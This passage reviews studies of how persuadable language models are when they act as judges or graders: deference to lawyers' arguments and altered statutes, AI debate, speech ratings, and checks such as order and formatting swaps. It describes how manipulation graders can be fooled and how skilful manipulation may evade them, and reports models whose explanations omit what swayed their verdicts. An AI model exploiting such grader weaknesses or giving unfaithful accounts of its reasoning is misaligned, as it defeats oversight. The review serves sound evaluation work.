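A high persuadability score isn't necessarily bad, because an advocate can win by finding a good point that the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made, to see how much the content mattered. If weaker advocates lost because they lacked good points, the summary should have helped them catch up.

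It helped a little. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 deciders, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had GPT-4o argue against itself, and GPT-5.1 against itself, with only one side having the summary. Four deciders judged both pairings, and the side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. If each match-up were an independent coin toss, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 0.4%. But the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all four deciders judged arguments by the same two models about the same 15 cases, so the match-ups weren't independent.

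Suttle and Lillis also found that persuadability was lower in the Irish cases than in the US ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models' knowledge is probably best for US law and weakest for Irish law, so Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that advocates with better knowledge of the law could make better legal points. With only five cases per country, though, the Irish cases may just have had a more obvious winner. The content of the arguments evidently plays some part in persuading these models, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

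The number of arguments also affected some deciders' choices. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, which is only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.12). Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the deciders did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the deciders consistently found it the least persuasive. The deciders may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the choices of two readers who agreed so little are weak evidence of what lawyers value.

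Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, so it isn't clear whether a 73% win rate for the better advocate is excessive. In a different experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced human judges but not GPT-4o. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier study. The cases varied in whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which had no legal bearing, and in whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the human judges did. That was only one case, and resisting sympathy doesn't show that a model would resist a clever argument.

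### Deference to legal documents

Models may defer to a statute even more readily than to an advocate, because a statute carries authority while an advocate is openly partisan. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested deference to statutes with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. Models answered with no documents, with the real laws, or with versions in which the researchers had altered details such as dates and scope to suggest a wrong answer. The instructions allowed models to disregard a document that seemed misleading. The researchers ran a similar test with medical exam questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing among four options would score 25%.

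| Model | Law: no document | Law: real | Law: altered | Medicine: no document | Medicine: accurate | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 68 | 32 | 63 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63 | 93 | 13 | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 98 | 14 | 87 | 90 | 19 |

Altered laws led models to abandon many answers they would otherwise have got right. Molfetta and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, and worse in larger models. But the difference between law and medicine depends a lot on the model. With altered documents, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law.

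The evidence on size is also weak. Llama 3.1 8B did best with altered laws, but it gained less from the real laws than most other models did, so it may have made less use of what it read. Size made little difference within the same family. Qwen-3 scored 18% at 4 billion parameters and 20% at 8 billion, and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same.

The models' belief may also have been reasonable, since a lawyer handed what looked like the official text of an obscure regulation would probably believe it too. A model that grades transcripts is likely to accept whatever is in its background documents. If there were a note above the deposit hearing that the tenant had a history of false claims, the grader would probably read her answers in that light, so someone needs to check such notes first.

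### One adviser or two

Hearing an opponent can protect people from a persuasive speaker who is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, participants questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer. In another 448, they heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides. Every session had three rounds.

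Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two debaters, but fell from 61% to 60% with a single adviser. The small change with a single adviser was the net result of large movements in both directions. People were more responsive to a correct case than to an incorrect one. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 75% switched when the adviser correctly disagreed, while 51% of those who started with the right answer gave it up after talking to an adviser assigned to argue against it.

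The advantage of debate was large and statistically significant for people with mainstream views (15 points), but smaller and not significant for sceptics (5 points). The comparison was with an adviser that was wrong about half the time. An adviser that tried to be accurate might have done better than a debate.

Models that played the same role as the participants also did better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. GPT-4o reached 70% and the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 71%, about the same as people. GPT-4o reached 77% to 79% when it was given a particular participant's background and beliefs.

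A model grading a transcript of a chatbot selling a fund reads one side's case, as it would in a session with a single adviser, perhaps with a few doubts from a customer who knows less than the chatbot. A cross-examination has two sides, but a parent without a lawyer may offer little opposing argument. Giving the grader the best honest reply to the speaker's argument might therefore help, though none of these studies tested this on judgments of manipulation.

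### Models and people rate speeches differently

Some graders have to score how persuasive a text is. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from a debating project on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some speeches came from expert human debaters, while others came from older software or consisted of arguments that software had strung together.

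The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. A rule such as "flag anything that scores 3 or more" would therefore flag different speeches depending on whether a model or a person scored them, even if both ranked them identically.

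Five of the models that agreed best with people then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them higher than the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is more persuasive to people. The models may have rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher because they were tidier, with clear paragraphs, an introduction and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings.

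### How susceptibility could distort a grader's verdict

None of these experiments had a model judge whether someone was being manipulative, so they can't show how often susceptibility to persuasion affects that judgment. Susceptibility could bias the judgment in either direction. If the landlord's lawyer persuades the grader that an exhausted mother can't have a reliable memory, the grader will rate his question as fair. If the tenant's mention of her baby sways the grader, it may rate the same question as cruel. Either way, the verdict would partly reflect which speaker had influenced the grader.

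If a grader misses skilful manipulation more often than clumsy manipulation, a persuasive AI system could look safer as it gets more skilful. Suppose a grader catches 80% of clumsy manipulation and 40% of the skilful kind. An old chatbot produces 100 manipulative replies, 90 of them clumsy, and the grader flags 76. A new chatbot also produces 100, but only 10 are clumsy, and the grader flags 44. The measured rate falls by more than 40%, although the new chatbot manipulates people just as often. These numbers are invented, but Google DeepMind's grader did miss many of the hard cases that people labelled as containing manipulative cues.

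### Checks on the grader

**Swapping the order.** A researcher can't reverse a conversation without ruining it, but can reverse the order of the possible answers, of two transcripts in a comparison, or of summaries of each side's case. The researcher should count how many verdicts change, as well as check whether the grader favours one position overall, because a grader with almost no overall preference can still change many verdicts. In Suttle and Lillis's test, GPT-5 nano chose the first party 51% of the time but changed the winner in more than half of the trials. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no average preference for either position in five model graders, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out frequent changes of verdict.

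In the same study of five graders, four strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain versions with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. *Style over Substance?* (2026) applied a similar check to models that review scientific papers. Rewriting a paper in more confident language, while keeping the same scientific content, often changed their decision to accept or reject it.

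This check needs more care with manipulation, because the wording itself can make a remark manipulative. Changing "You can't really be sure, can you?" to "Are you sure?" removes some of the pressure on the witness, so a good grader might change its answer. Researchers should start with features that shouldn't matter, such as layout, grammar and spelling, and have people confirm that both versions seem equally manipulative.

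A grader's explanation can't replace these tests, because it may leave out what influenced the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Mariorivad and Rohban (2025) labeled answers as written by, for instance, an expert or a language model. The labels shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels and cited the quality of the content instead.

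Robinson and colleagues reduced the effect of bad advice by splitting the decision into three queries. The first extracted the suggested action, the second rated that action without seeing the adviser's words, and the third chose an action independently. This raised success under bad advice by 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. Both methods also made the models reject good advice, which lowered their success with a helpful adviser by 16 to 17 points. Telling a grader to be suspicious could similarly lead it to make false accusations.

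For a courtroom transcript, one model could list the factual claims in neutral words, and another could check them against the case file without reading the speeches. This would help only with manipulation that relies on false claims.

In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed a model grader's work on 50 appeal cases. Agreement on the grader's one categorical judgment was only moderate (kappa 0.45), and correlations for its other scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. A comparison like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts agreed with each other. The experts should also read the reordered and restyled versions, with each person seeing only one version of a text. If layout changes alter their verdicts as often as the grader's, replacing the grader with experts wouldn't solve the problem.
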